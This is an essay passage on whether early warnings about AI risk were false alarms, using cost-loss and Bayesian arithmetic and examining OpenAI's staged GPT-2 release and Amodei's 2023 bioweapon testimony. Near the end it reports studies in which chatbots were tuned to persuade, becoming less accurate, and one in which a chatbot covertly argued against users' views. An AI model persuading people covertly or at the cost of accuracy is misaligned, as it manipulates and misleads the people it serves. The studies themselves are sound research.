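# The cost of early warnings about AI risk

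## What makes a warning early, and when it is still worth giving

An early warning about AI risk is a public statement that AI may cause some harm, made before the harm has happened so that others will act in time. AI companies, researchers and forecasters have given many such warnings since 2019. Some developers held back a model because they thought it too dangerous to release. Others warned of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, or named a year by which AI might surpass its makers. When a withheld model came out and no disaster followed, or a predicted year was pushed back, critics said the warning had been a false alarm. How fair that criticism is depends on what the warner claimed, how confidently they claimed it, and what people would have had to give up to heed the warning.

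The phrase "cry wolf" comes from one of Aesop's fables. In the Library of Congress' version, *The Shepherd Boy & the Wolf*, a boy shouts that a wolf is attacking his flock, and the villagers drop their work and come running, only to find him laughing at his trick. He does it again a few days later. When a wolf really comes, nobody answers his shouts, and he loses a great many sheep. The moral is about lying, because the boy knew there was no wolf the first two times.

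People now use "crying wolf" far more loosely, for anyone who raises an alarm in good faith about something that then doesn't happen. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, objects to this on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. She observes that the phrase has mostly lost its suggestion of deceit but is still shaming. Several people have asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf over some earlier GPT model (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models), and she reflexively assured them that sheeremembered no such thing. She came to think this was a bad answer, because in giving it she conceded that even one unfulfilled alarm would be disgraceful. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found evidence of a similar fear across the ten studies in *Crying wolf*, where people hesitated to warn about unlikely but large risks because they expected blame if nothing happened.

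### Four reasons why nothing has happened

A false alarm is a warning of harm that does not occur within the period the warning covers. A premature warning is a warning of harm that had not occurred when people judged the warning, whether or not it occurred later. Neither term implies that the warner made a mistake. A warning that covers no particular period can stay premature forever without becoming a false alarm.

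When a predicted harm hasn't happened, the simplest explanation is that the warning was false. Some people expected the world to end in December 2012, when a cycle of the Maya calendar closed, and the prediction had no basis. But the harm may also still be coming. People who warned of a severe pandemic throughout the 2010s looked premature until 2020.

A warning can also look mistaken because people acted on it and averted the harm. In 1993 the computer engineer Peter de Jager published an article called "Doomsday 2000", about programs that stored the year as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. Organisations repaired their software, the date passed with little disruption, and many people decided that there had been nothing to fix. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought this sort of hindsight deeply unjust. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of his book in the Claremont Review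 of Books, quotes with approval his statement that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming."

The last possibility is that the warner gave the event a small probability and it did not happen. If a surgeon tells a patient that an operation carries a 2% risk of death, the patient's survival does not make the warning a mistake.

In all four cases, observers see that somebody gave a warning and nothing happened. SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003, shows how hard it can be to tell the cases apart. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online retelling of the fable, treats it as a low-probability pandemic that happened not to occur. But health authorities also isolated patients and traced their contacts, so it could just as well count as an averted harm, and nobody can know what would have happened without those measures. The parable wrongly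 puts the H1N1 influenza of 2009 in the same group. H1N1 did become a pandemic, though a milder one than many had feared. A warning that the virus would spread was therefore right, while a warning of mass death was a false alarm, and few people remember afterward which one a warner gave.

Warners can avoid some of this confusion by giving a number and a time period, which observers can at least check against the outcome. It is harder to tell whether precautions averted a harm, because that requires a comparison with a place that took none.

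### The cost-loss rule

Whether a warning was worth giving does not depend on whether the harm arrived. The standard test in meteorology is the cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of a precaution, C, with the expected loss without it. That expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability of the harm and L is the loss if it strikes an unprepared victim. Since the precaution costs C whether or not the harm comes, it is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

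In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the cost-loss ratio (C/L) to the fable, using modern prices. Six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, so a response costs $60. A wolf takes three sheep at $200 each, so the loss is $600. C/L is therefore 0.1, and an honest boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false. The villagers in the story ignored the third alarm, which was real, because the first two were false. The boy's false alarm ratio (the share of warnings not followed by harm) was about 67%, well below 90%, so by this arithmetic the villagers gave up too soon.

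Grace uses a larger ratio, in which losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a wasted trip to the pasture. Acting on a 1% chance of a wolf then breaks even, because a hundred trips are as bad as losing the one flock they save, and ninety-nine of them find no wolf. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same ratio to explain panic attacks. If running from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion's attack does harm equal to 10,000, an animal does best to run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms, and that these false alarms are normal.

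That figure is a ceiling, because it holds only for noises that carry exactly a 1% chance of a lion. The same animal will also run from noises that carry a 30% or an 80% chance, and it will often be right about those. Under Roulston and Smith's formula, a forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and who warns at anything above 10%, has a false alarm ratio of 45%, half the 90% ceiling for that threshold. So even when the stakes are very lopsided, a long and unbroken run of false alarms is still evidence against a warner, unless the warner said each time that the danger was unlikely.

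The rule also assumes that the precaution works completely. If it prevents only half of the loss, the break-even probability doubles, from 1% to 2% in Grace's example. A more serious problem is that nobody knows L for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a warner who makes L large enough can justify any precaution at any probability. Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, has the same weakness. The opposite habit also lets one term decide the comparison regardless of the others. A reader who replied to Grace complained that people refuse to act on a possible catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% sure of it, and called this a reversal of Pascal's Wager.

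Another, more practical reply to Grace is that the boy and the villagers have different stakes. The boy may face a ratio of 100 to 1, while his neighbours, who own fewer sheep and have their own work to do, face only 10 to 1. They break even at a 10% chance of a wolf, which means at most nine false alarms for each wolf. An alarm at 5% is therefore worth giving for the boy but not worth answering for the villagers. By the twentieth false alarm they have sensibly stopped coming, and because all his shouts sound alike, they also ignore the twenty-first, when there is a wolf, even though nobody has lied or miscalculated. Much the same could happen with AI, because a company that delays a product bears most of the cost of the delay but only a small part of the loss if the product does widespread harm.

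A single false alarm seems to do little damage to people's willingness to respond if someone explains it (Mackie 2023, *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*). Roulston and Smith consider what a forecaster should do if false alarms do make people less responsive. In their simplest model, the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn, so if warnings start at 10%, one person in ten responds. When precautions cost little relative to the loss, the forecaster does best to wait until the probability reaches about 58%. That is far above the threshold the cost-loss rule recommends, and close to the 60% at which Britain's Met Office issued its early warnings of severe weather.

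Raising the warning threshold helps much less when disasters are rare. If listeners are very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, it cuts the expected cost by less than 5%, because the forecaster hardly ever gives a warning. Roulston and Smith prefer to publish the probability itself. A forecaster who only shouts "wolf" is implicitly guessing the listeners' cost-loss ratio and their tolerance of false alarms. If the forecaster instead reports a 5% chance of a wolf, the shepherd can go and look while his neighbours stay in bed, and none of them has reason to feel cheated.

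The boy in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* gives a probability with his warning, but this does not save him. He shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find none and call him an alarmist. He gives the same figure the next day, and fewer of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. The villagers reason poorly, since even if the boy's 5% is right, no wolf will come on the first two days about 90% of the time. But a reader of the parable pointed out that "5%" could mean two things. The boy might be reporting a standing 5% chance that a wolf will come on any given evening, and villagers who panic at that have misunderstood him. Or he might be raising the alarm every time his own estimate passes 5%, and then people will learn to ignore him as they ignore car alarms.

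### How far silence should lower trust

When a warning includes a probability, listeners can also work out how much a quiet period should count against the warner. Suppose a warner puts the chance of some disaster at 5% a year, a sceptic puts it at 0.1% a year, and ten years pass without one. The chance of ten quiet years is 0.60 if the warner is right (0.95 to the tenth power) and 0.99 if the sceptic is right. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the ratio of these chances is how strongly the quiet decade favours the sceptic, which is only about 1.65 to 1. A listener who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should still give the warner a 38% chance of being right.

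Ten quiet years count much more heavily against a warner who had said 50% a year. On that forecast, the chance of ten quiet years was about one in a thousand, so they favour the sceptic by about 1,000 to 1.

| Warner's stated chance per year | Chance of ten quiet years if the warner is right | Odds in favour of a sceptic who says 0.1% | Trust left in the warner, from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|
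| 1% | 0.90 | 1.09 to 1 | 48% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 1.65 to 1 | 38% |
| 20% | 0.11 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |

So how much being early counts against a warner depends mostly on the confidence they stated. At 5% a year, it would take about 46 quiet years to reach odds of even 10 to 1 against. If people took precautions in the meantime, the calculation is also too harsh, because the 5% described what would happen without those precautions. But if a warner says 5% and the newspapers report "soon", readers will apply the bottom row of the table.

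The same arithmetic explains why honest worriers should expect to look foolish fairly often. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, notes that someone who gives a new danger a 10% chance of being real should expect to grow less worried about 90% of the time, once the facts become clear. Grace proposes collecting the predictions of a person or a movement and scoring them together, for instance with the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between stated probabilities and outcomes. When someone gives dangers small probabilities, one that fails to appear is very little evidence about their judgment, but fifty provide some.

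### Hazards that grow with time

All of this assumed a risk that stays the same from year to year. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that past false alarms are even weaker evidence when the risk is rising. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. Alexander doesn't count it as a failed prediction to say that something bound to happen eventually might happen now.

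Alexander uses the same arithmetic as the table. Suppose one theory gives each delivery of a new American weapon to Ukraine a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike, and another gives it no chance. If the two theories start out equally likely, three deliveries without a strike lower the probability of the first only to 48.5%. Alexander sees the patient's mistake in debates over AI too, where some people reason that safety advocates were wrong to fear models of one size, then wrong about models ten times larger, then wrong again about even larger ones.

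Without limits, this argument could excuse any number of alarms, as Alexander recognises. He imagines a pundit called Penny Panic who announces before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. They win, democracy survives, and she repeats the warning. The drug example does not cover her, because her disaster does not become more likely with each election. How fast she loses credibility should depend on the probability she gave. A listener who gives equal weight to her 90% and his own near-zero estimate starts at 45%, and should be down to 0.09% after three safe terms. If she had said 2%, his estimate should barely have changed. The defence therefore works only for people with an independent reason to think that the hazard is rising and that a dangerous level exists.

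Even then, a warning should lose some credibility as time passes and nothing happens. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out the mathematics using a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. In general, if the starting probability is h and there are n drawers, then after i empty ones the chance that the letter is in the desk is h(n − i)/(n − ih), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is h/(n − ih). As the search goes on, the first probability falls and the second rises. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both are 33%.

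Each harmless dose can give Alexander's doctor a good reason to watch the next one more closely. But it should also make the doctor a little less sure that the drug is dangerous at any dose a patient would take. Only a searcher who was certain from the start, with h equal to 1, never has to become less sure. Alexander comes close to that certainty about AI when he writes that it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous. He may well be right, but most of his argument depends on that premise, and it needs evidence of its own, such as measurements of what each new model can do.

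Someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days, with every day equally likely, should be almost as confident after the first day passes without it. After 990 such days, the odds are about even. Many warnings have no deadline, so the warner can keep extending the period. This protects the warner's reputation only up to a point, because listeners have no reason to give much credit to someone who can never be shown to be wrong.

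Alexander's argument is also about belief, and doesn't address what is lost with each round of caution. The cost-loss rule applies again at each step. A doctor who forbade 100, 250 and 500 mg would have denied the patient three harmless doses that might have helped, while requiring a blood test before each dose would have been only a small inconvenience. Alexander was defending California's SB 1047, an AI bill to require safety tests on the largest models. A test that imposes little burden can be worth repeating before each of ten successive models, even if the odds of harm are too low to justify banning any one of them.

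## GPT-2 in 2019: the language model released in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a text, which lets it write. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for several paragraphs in a matching style. Its writing was fluent but didn't always make sense. It sometimes described fires burning under water, and OpenAI's researchers needed a few tries to get a good sample. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

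### A hedged announcement and its headlines

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four kinds of misuse: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People could already write all of these by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would make them cheap enough to produce in bulk. It called its release decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for a discussion. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

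The headlines were less tentative. Wired's was "Too Dangerous to Make Public", which Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* described as the magazine's interpretation of what OpenAI had said. TechRadar wrote of a system "deemed too dangerous to release". By November, The Verge's headline attributed the phrase "too dangerous" to OpenAI, as preserved in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous To Share*. OpenAI's February announcement doesn't contain the phrase.

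OpenAI's staff later explained that they had never known GPT-2 to be dangerous but weren't sure that it was safe, The Next Web reported. They were also more worried about text generators in general than about this one. That is a much weaker claim than the headlines made, but the journalists' reading was natural. If a lab withholds a model and gives "malicious applications" as the reason, most people will conclude that the lab thinks the model is dangerous. OpenAI could have prevented some of this confusion by giving a probability or a time frame, but the announcement has neither. The closest thing to a date came from Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, who said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) that the technology might be mature enough for propaganda in one or two years.

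### Four models in nine months

OpenAI ended up publishing GPT-2 in four steps. (Its earlier posts give slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller models.)

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple program for detecting them |
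| August | 774 million | A first report on the release, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

The GPT-2 release is now the standard example of a staged release, in which a developer publishes a model in steps and watches for harm in between. But OpenAI didn't announce it as one. In February it committed only to another discussion, and it adopted the term "staged release" in May, when the second model came out. So people who complained in February that OpenAI had no plan to publish the full model were right, based on what it had said by then.

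Between the release stages, OpenAI shared the larger models with four outside groups, under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further on a particular subject. Every extra partner made a leak more likely. The partnerships also took a lot of negotiating, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole process.

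### What OpenAI looked for and what it found

Solaiman and colleagues sort possible attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier is people with few skills and little money, who may be ideologues or just curious. The middle tier is people who can program moderately well and could build something like a spam tool. The top tier is advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups, often working for a state, that pursue long-term aims.

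To find out what the lower tiers were doing, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Its staff found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few explicit plans, but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. These people mostly didn't understand machine learning. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues believe that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted it. So the warning drew some ill-intentioned people to the model, though apparently not very capable ones.

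OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by reading forums, which is a poor way to detect an intelligence service. It acknowledged in its report that top-tier groups had the most resources and motivation to misuse the model and were the hardest to observe, and it mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, had named a foreign power as the most likely abuser, because it could easily spend $100,000 or so on a disinformation campaign. OpenAI's finding of "minimal evidence of misuse" is therefore decent evidence about amateurs and spammers but weak evidence about the foreign powers Howard worried about.

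Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain tested GPT-2's writing on readers. In an early experiment, they had GPT-2 continue the opening of a real New York Times article and picked out the most readable results by hand. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found these credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles.

The researchers then stopped hand-picking the stories, since a propagandist producing text in bulk wouldn't do so. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models from the first sentence of an article about a North Korean cargo ship, and a script removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the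 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

Many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. One reader objected that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long and bitter nuclear wars, but nobody said they suspected that the author was a machine.

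OpenAI drew opposite lessons from these results. In August, the 72% figure made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. In November, OpenAI wrote that the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the final model. This second argument works only because the 774-million model was already public. Measured from the 355-million model, the gain was 0.84 points instead of 0.19. A developer that always compares the next model with the previous one can end up publishing a model it would have refused to release in a single step.

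In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) found that people mostly couldn't tell GPT-2's news stories from human ones, but that reading them did little to change people's views on foreign policy. This is probably the most useful result of the episode for judging how much harm GPT-2 could have done, and it came out a year after the release.

OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, which is less useful than it sounds. Suppose that one in a thousand posts on a website is synthetic, and that the detector is right about 95% of posts of either kind. Out of 100,000 posts, it will correctly flag 95 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 4,995 human ones, so about 98% of its flags will be false. OpenAI said a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The Middlebury group had meanwhile trained GPT-2 further on white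 supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The resulting models produced fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology, and an existing detector missed most of it.

### The students who rebuilt it

Howard had estimated in February that another organisation could train a copy of GPT-2 in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica. They had no experience with language models, and Google provided the cloud computing, worth about $50,000. With colleagues, they argued in *OpenGPT-2* that if they could do it, many other people could too, and that withholding the original therefore protected nobody.

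Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also built a copy and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In his *Addendum*, he admitted that his model wasn't perfect but worried that somebody could use it as a shortcut to a better one. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and most had kept quiet about it. When OpenAI released the full model in November, other developers had already released larger ones.

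Whether replication made the delay pointless depends on who was being delayed. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that publishing research helps only a middle group of attackers, who can use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. A state could have trained its own GPT-2, and a forum troll could do little with the raw model. Withholding it hindered people in between, such as a spammer who could run a program but didn't have $50,000 to replicate the model. Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should disregard the argument that somebody else will publish anyway, and instead ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow.

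That answer is ethically fair, but whatever policy the field should have had, OpenAI's delay lasted six months before a public copy existed.

### Outside study and the charge of hype

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected less to OpenAI withholding the full model than to how it did so. EFF complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and had shown the full model to a few journalists but not to academics, who therefore could not study the risks or find ways to reduce them. It also disliked the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the manufacturer, waits for a fix, and then publishes. But no company could fix people's tendency to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing.

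Shevlane and Dafoe agree that the analogy fails, but they conclude nearly the opposite, that the security benefits of openness are probably weaker in AI than in computer security. Openness works well in computer security because a fix is usually quick, complete and easy to distribute. Where no such fix exists, as with fake text, publication helps defenders less but helps attackers just as much.

Cohen told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding large language models slowed down the defence, because they were the best tools available for spotting text that similar models had written. The evidence on this is mixed. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had found that its own fake-news generator, Grover, was the best detector of Grover's writing. But OpenAI built its detector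 on RoBERTa, a smaller model that doesn't generate text, and it beat one built on a GPT-2 of the same size. The detector did need plenty of GPT-2's output to learn from, which OpenAI had published in May without publishing the model.

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, thought secrecy was the wrong defence. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, he distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. A doctored photograph loses most of its power once people know how easily photographs can be doctored, whereas knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. An opposing article, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang's comparison also doesn't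 address OpenAI's worry about volume, since Photoshop still takes a person some minutes per picture. But he would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had named an end date, which was also close to what the EFF wanted.

Some critics also suspected that the staged release was a bid for publicity. Ryan Lowe, a researcher at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, explained the theory in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). Newspapers will cover research if they can present it as dangerous, and the coverage makes both the lab and its safety work look more important. There is circumstantial evidence for this, since OpenAI briefed selected journalists in advance under an embargo so that their stories all appeared on the same day. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist,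 mocked OpenAI's caution by asking whether people should stop having babies, since every new human might also spread fake news.

None of this shows why OpenAI did it. Embargoes are routine, and a lab that sincerely wants to start a public discussion needs publicity as much as a lab that wants attention. Howard, who couldn't decide whether OpenAI should have released the model, thought the academics were overlooking the effect of a working example. He had warned about this kind of misuse for some time, but people took it seriously only once they could see one. Still, the briefing made it impossible for outsiders to check the claim on the day it became public, and OpenAI could easily have invited a few sceptical academics as well.

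### A cheap precaution and a rehearsal

OpenAI's staged release had little downside. Outside researchers went without the full model for nine months, and for three of those they could use the Brown students' copy. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution with so little downside is worth taking even if serious harm is unlikely. But this one could at best postpone the harm, so its benefit was small too. OpenAI never quantified either, so nobody can say with confidence that the benefit was larger than the downside.

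Clark defended the staged release as practice. He told MIT Technology Review that if people eventually built AI as capable as a human, they would need earlier examples of how to handle risky research, and since there weren't any, OpenAI had to make some. Some sceptics accepted this. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little for a model so easy to replicate, but gave future projects an alternative to simply publishing. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned "all the fanfare". His institute had staged its own release of Grover, and the AI company Hugging Face held back some of its models.

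When a developer practises a cautious release on a weak model, the public may not realise it is practice. Critics had long used GPT-2 as a stock example of hype by 2026, when the stakes were higher and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

Most machine learning researchers seem to have been less hostile to the general idea than the reaction online suggested. In September and October 2019, between OpenAI's third and fourth releases, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it, although only 20% agreed strongly. While 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the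 trained model, which OpenAI had withheld.

This result shows support for review before publication, not for how OpenAI used it. In the survey question, review meant a serious discussion before publication, which could easily end with the researchers publishing everything. Only 17% of the people Zhang and colleagues contacted took part, and those who cared about publication ethics may have been more likely to respond. Still, respondents trusted OpenAI more than most of the other companies listed, so the February announcement can't have ruined its reputation with them.

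### What became of the feared harm

Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, demonstrated a misuse of GPT-2 in October 2019, before the full model was released. He used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), he reports that volunteers did no better than chance at picking them out. Weiss told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments. There is no sign that people with worse intentions did the same on a large scale.

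Concern grew again after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, this time centred on elections. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that one of his greatest concerns was the ability of such models to manipulate and persuade people, given that an election was coming the next year. Experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, published in January 2024, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the following two years, with AI as a major reason.

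Reviews of the 2024 elections found much less trouble from AI fakes than the forecasts had suggested. One fake did reach thousands of voters before the New Hampshire primary, in a phone call where an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. But in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found no intent to deceive in half of 78 known cases from around the world. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Stockwell and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the American result, but warned that there was very little data on how it affected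 voters.

These reviews are better evidence about pictures and voices than about text. A fluent paragraph under a false name is much harder to notice than a fake video of a candidate, so it is less likely to get into a collection of 78 cases. The evidence on text comes mostly from investigations of particular campaigns. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had shut down five covert influence operations, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that had used its models to write and translate comments and articles. None had gained a much larger audience by doing so. *Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) examines a Russian-backed site that posed as an American news outlet and began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles in the autumn of 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them as persuasive as the old ones,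 which is very close to what OpenAI described in 2019.

Research on persuasion has also moved from fake articles to conversation, where AI is much more persuasive. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about politics. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to pack in facts and evidence made the models considerably more convincing but less accurate. By June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised almost three times as much in real donations as experienced canvassers.

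An experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, suggests a limit to covert persuasion by AI. Its 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject arose. After eight weeks their views had moved by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

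Together, these results point to a different danger from the one OpenAI had in mind in 2019. AI persuades best when people argue with it, which participants in an experiment do because researchers ask them to. A propagandist has to get people's attention first, and it isn't clear that flooding the internet with cheap text would do that.

### False, early or still open

The announcement seems to have been a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, although it set no deadline and so can't be conclusively proven wrong. Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, and no large-scale abuse of it has come to light. Precautions are unlikely to be the reason, because there were none after that month. The nine-month delay could have helped only by giving people time to prepare, and a detector that missed one text in twenty did little to prepare them. A state may have used the model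 secretly, but it could have built a similar one without OpenAI's release.

The warning about text generators in general was early. All of the misuses OpenAI listed are now common. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) found that 54% of people who were sent personalised phishing messages written by AI clicked on the links, the same share as for messages by human experts. But the Russian-backed site started using AI more than four years after the announcement, and Clark had guessed one or two. In a 2024 essay looking back on GPT-2, Clark, by then at Anthropic, compared his position to that of a trader who may be right about what will happen but still has little chance of getting the timing right. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes the essay and adds that a model of GPT-2's class now costs about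 $20 to train.

It is still unclear whether synthetic text will seriously damage elections. Judging by the evidence so far, the forecasts for 2024 were too gloomy, but there is least evidence about text, and the AI systems of 2026 produce far better arguments than those available to campaigns in 2024.

The critics' record is mixed as well. They were right that GPT-2 was easy to replicate and that OpenAI had not properly assessed the risks. The academics who thought a larger version of an old model was nothing special were badly wrong, since making models larger is a good part of how OpenAI got from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. The EFF warned that other labs would copy OpenAI's secrecy, until an open science became an arms race between companies. OpenAI didn't publish the trained version of GPT-3 in 2020 and has kept its flagship models closed ever since, as have several of its main rivals. They would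 probably have done so for commercial reasons even if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full on the first day.

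## The 2023 warning that AI would soon help people make biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. OpenAI had put no date on its worries about GPT-2. Amodei's period ended in July 2026, so his warning can now be compared with what happened.

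### What Amodei claimed

Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Some steps in making one take specialised knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that AI systems at the time could supply some of this knowledge, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the pace of progress, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI systems would "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years if developers didn't put appropriate safeguards in place. Such systems could greatly increase the number of people with the technical ability to mount a large-scale attack.

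The warning is about what AI would be able to do between July 2025 and July 2026, and it doesn't predict an attack. Amodei gave no probability, and "substantial" could mean 10% or 60%. The warning applies only if safeguards are missing or inadequate.

The spoken version of the warning, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, leaves out the condition about safeguards. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gives only the short end of the period, "as little as two years".

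Amodei described the research in outline and offered senators a private briefing on the rest, so outsiders couldn't check it. Critics had made the same complaint about GPT-2. Anthropic had a better reason to withhold details than OpenAI did, because a full account would have shown attackers which gaps AI could fill.

### Two early trials

How much AI helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could do without it. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet alone. A chatbot that repeats what is on a public web page provides very little uplift. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) cites only one earlier study that made this comparison. That study came out the same month as OpenAI's paper, half a year after the Senate hearing.

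That study came from RAND, an American research institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams of three people play attackers and plan one of four kinds of biological attack. All the teams could use the internet. For each kind of attack, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different one. DailyAI reported that no team came up with a workable plan. RAND concluded that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

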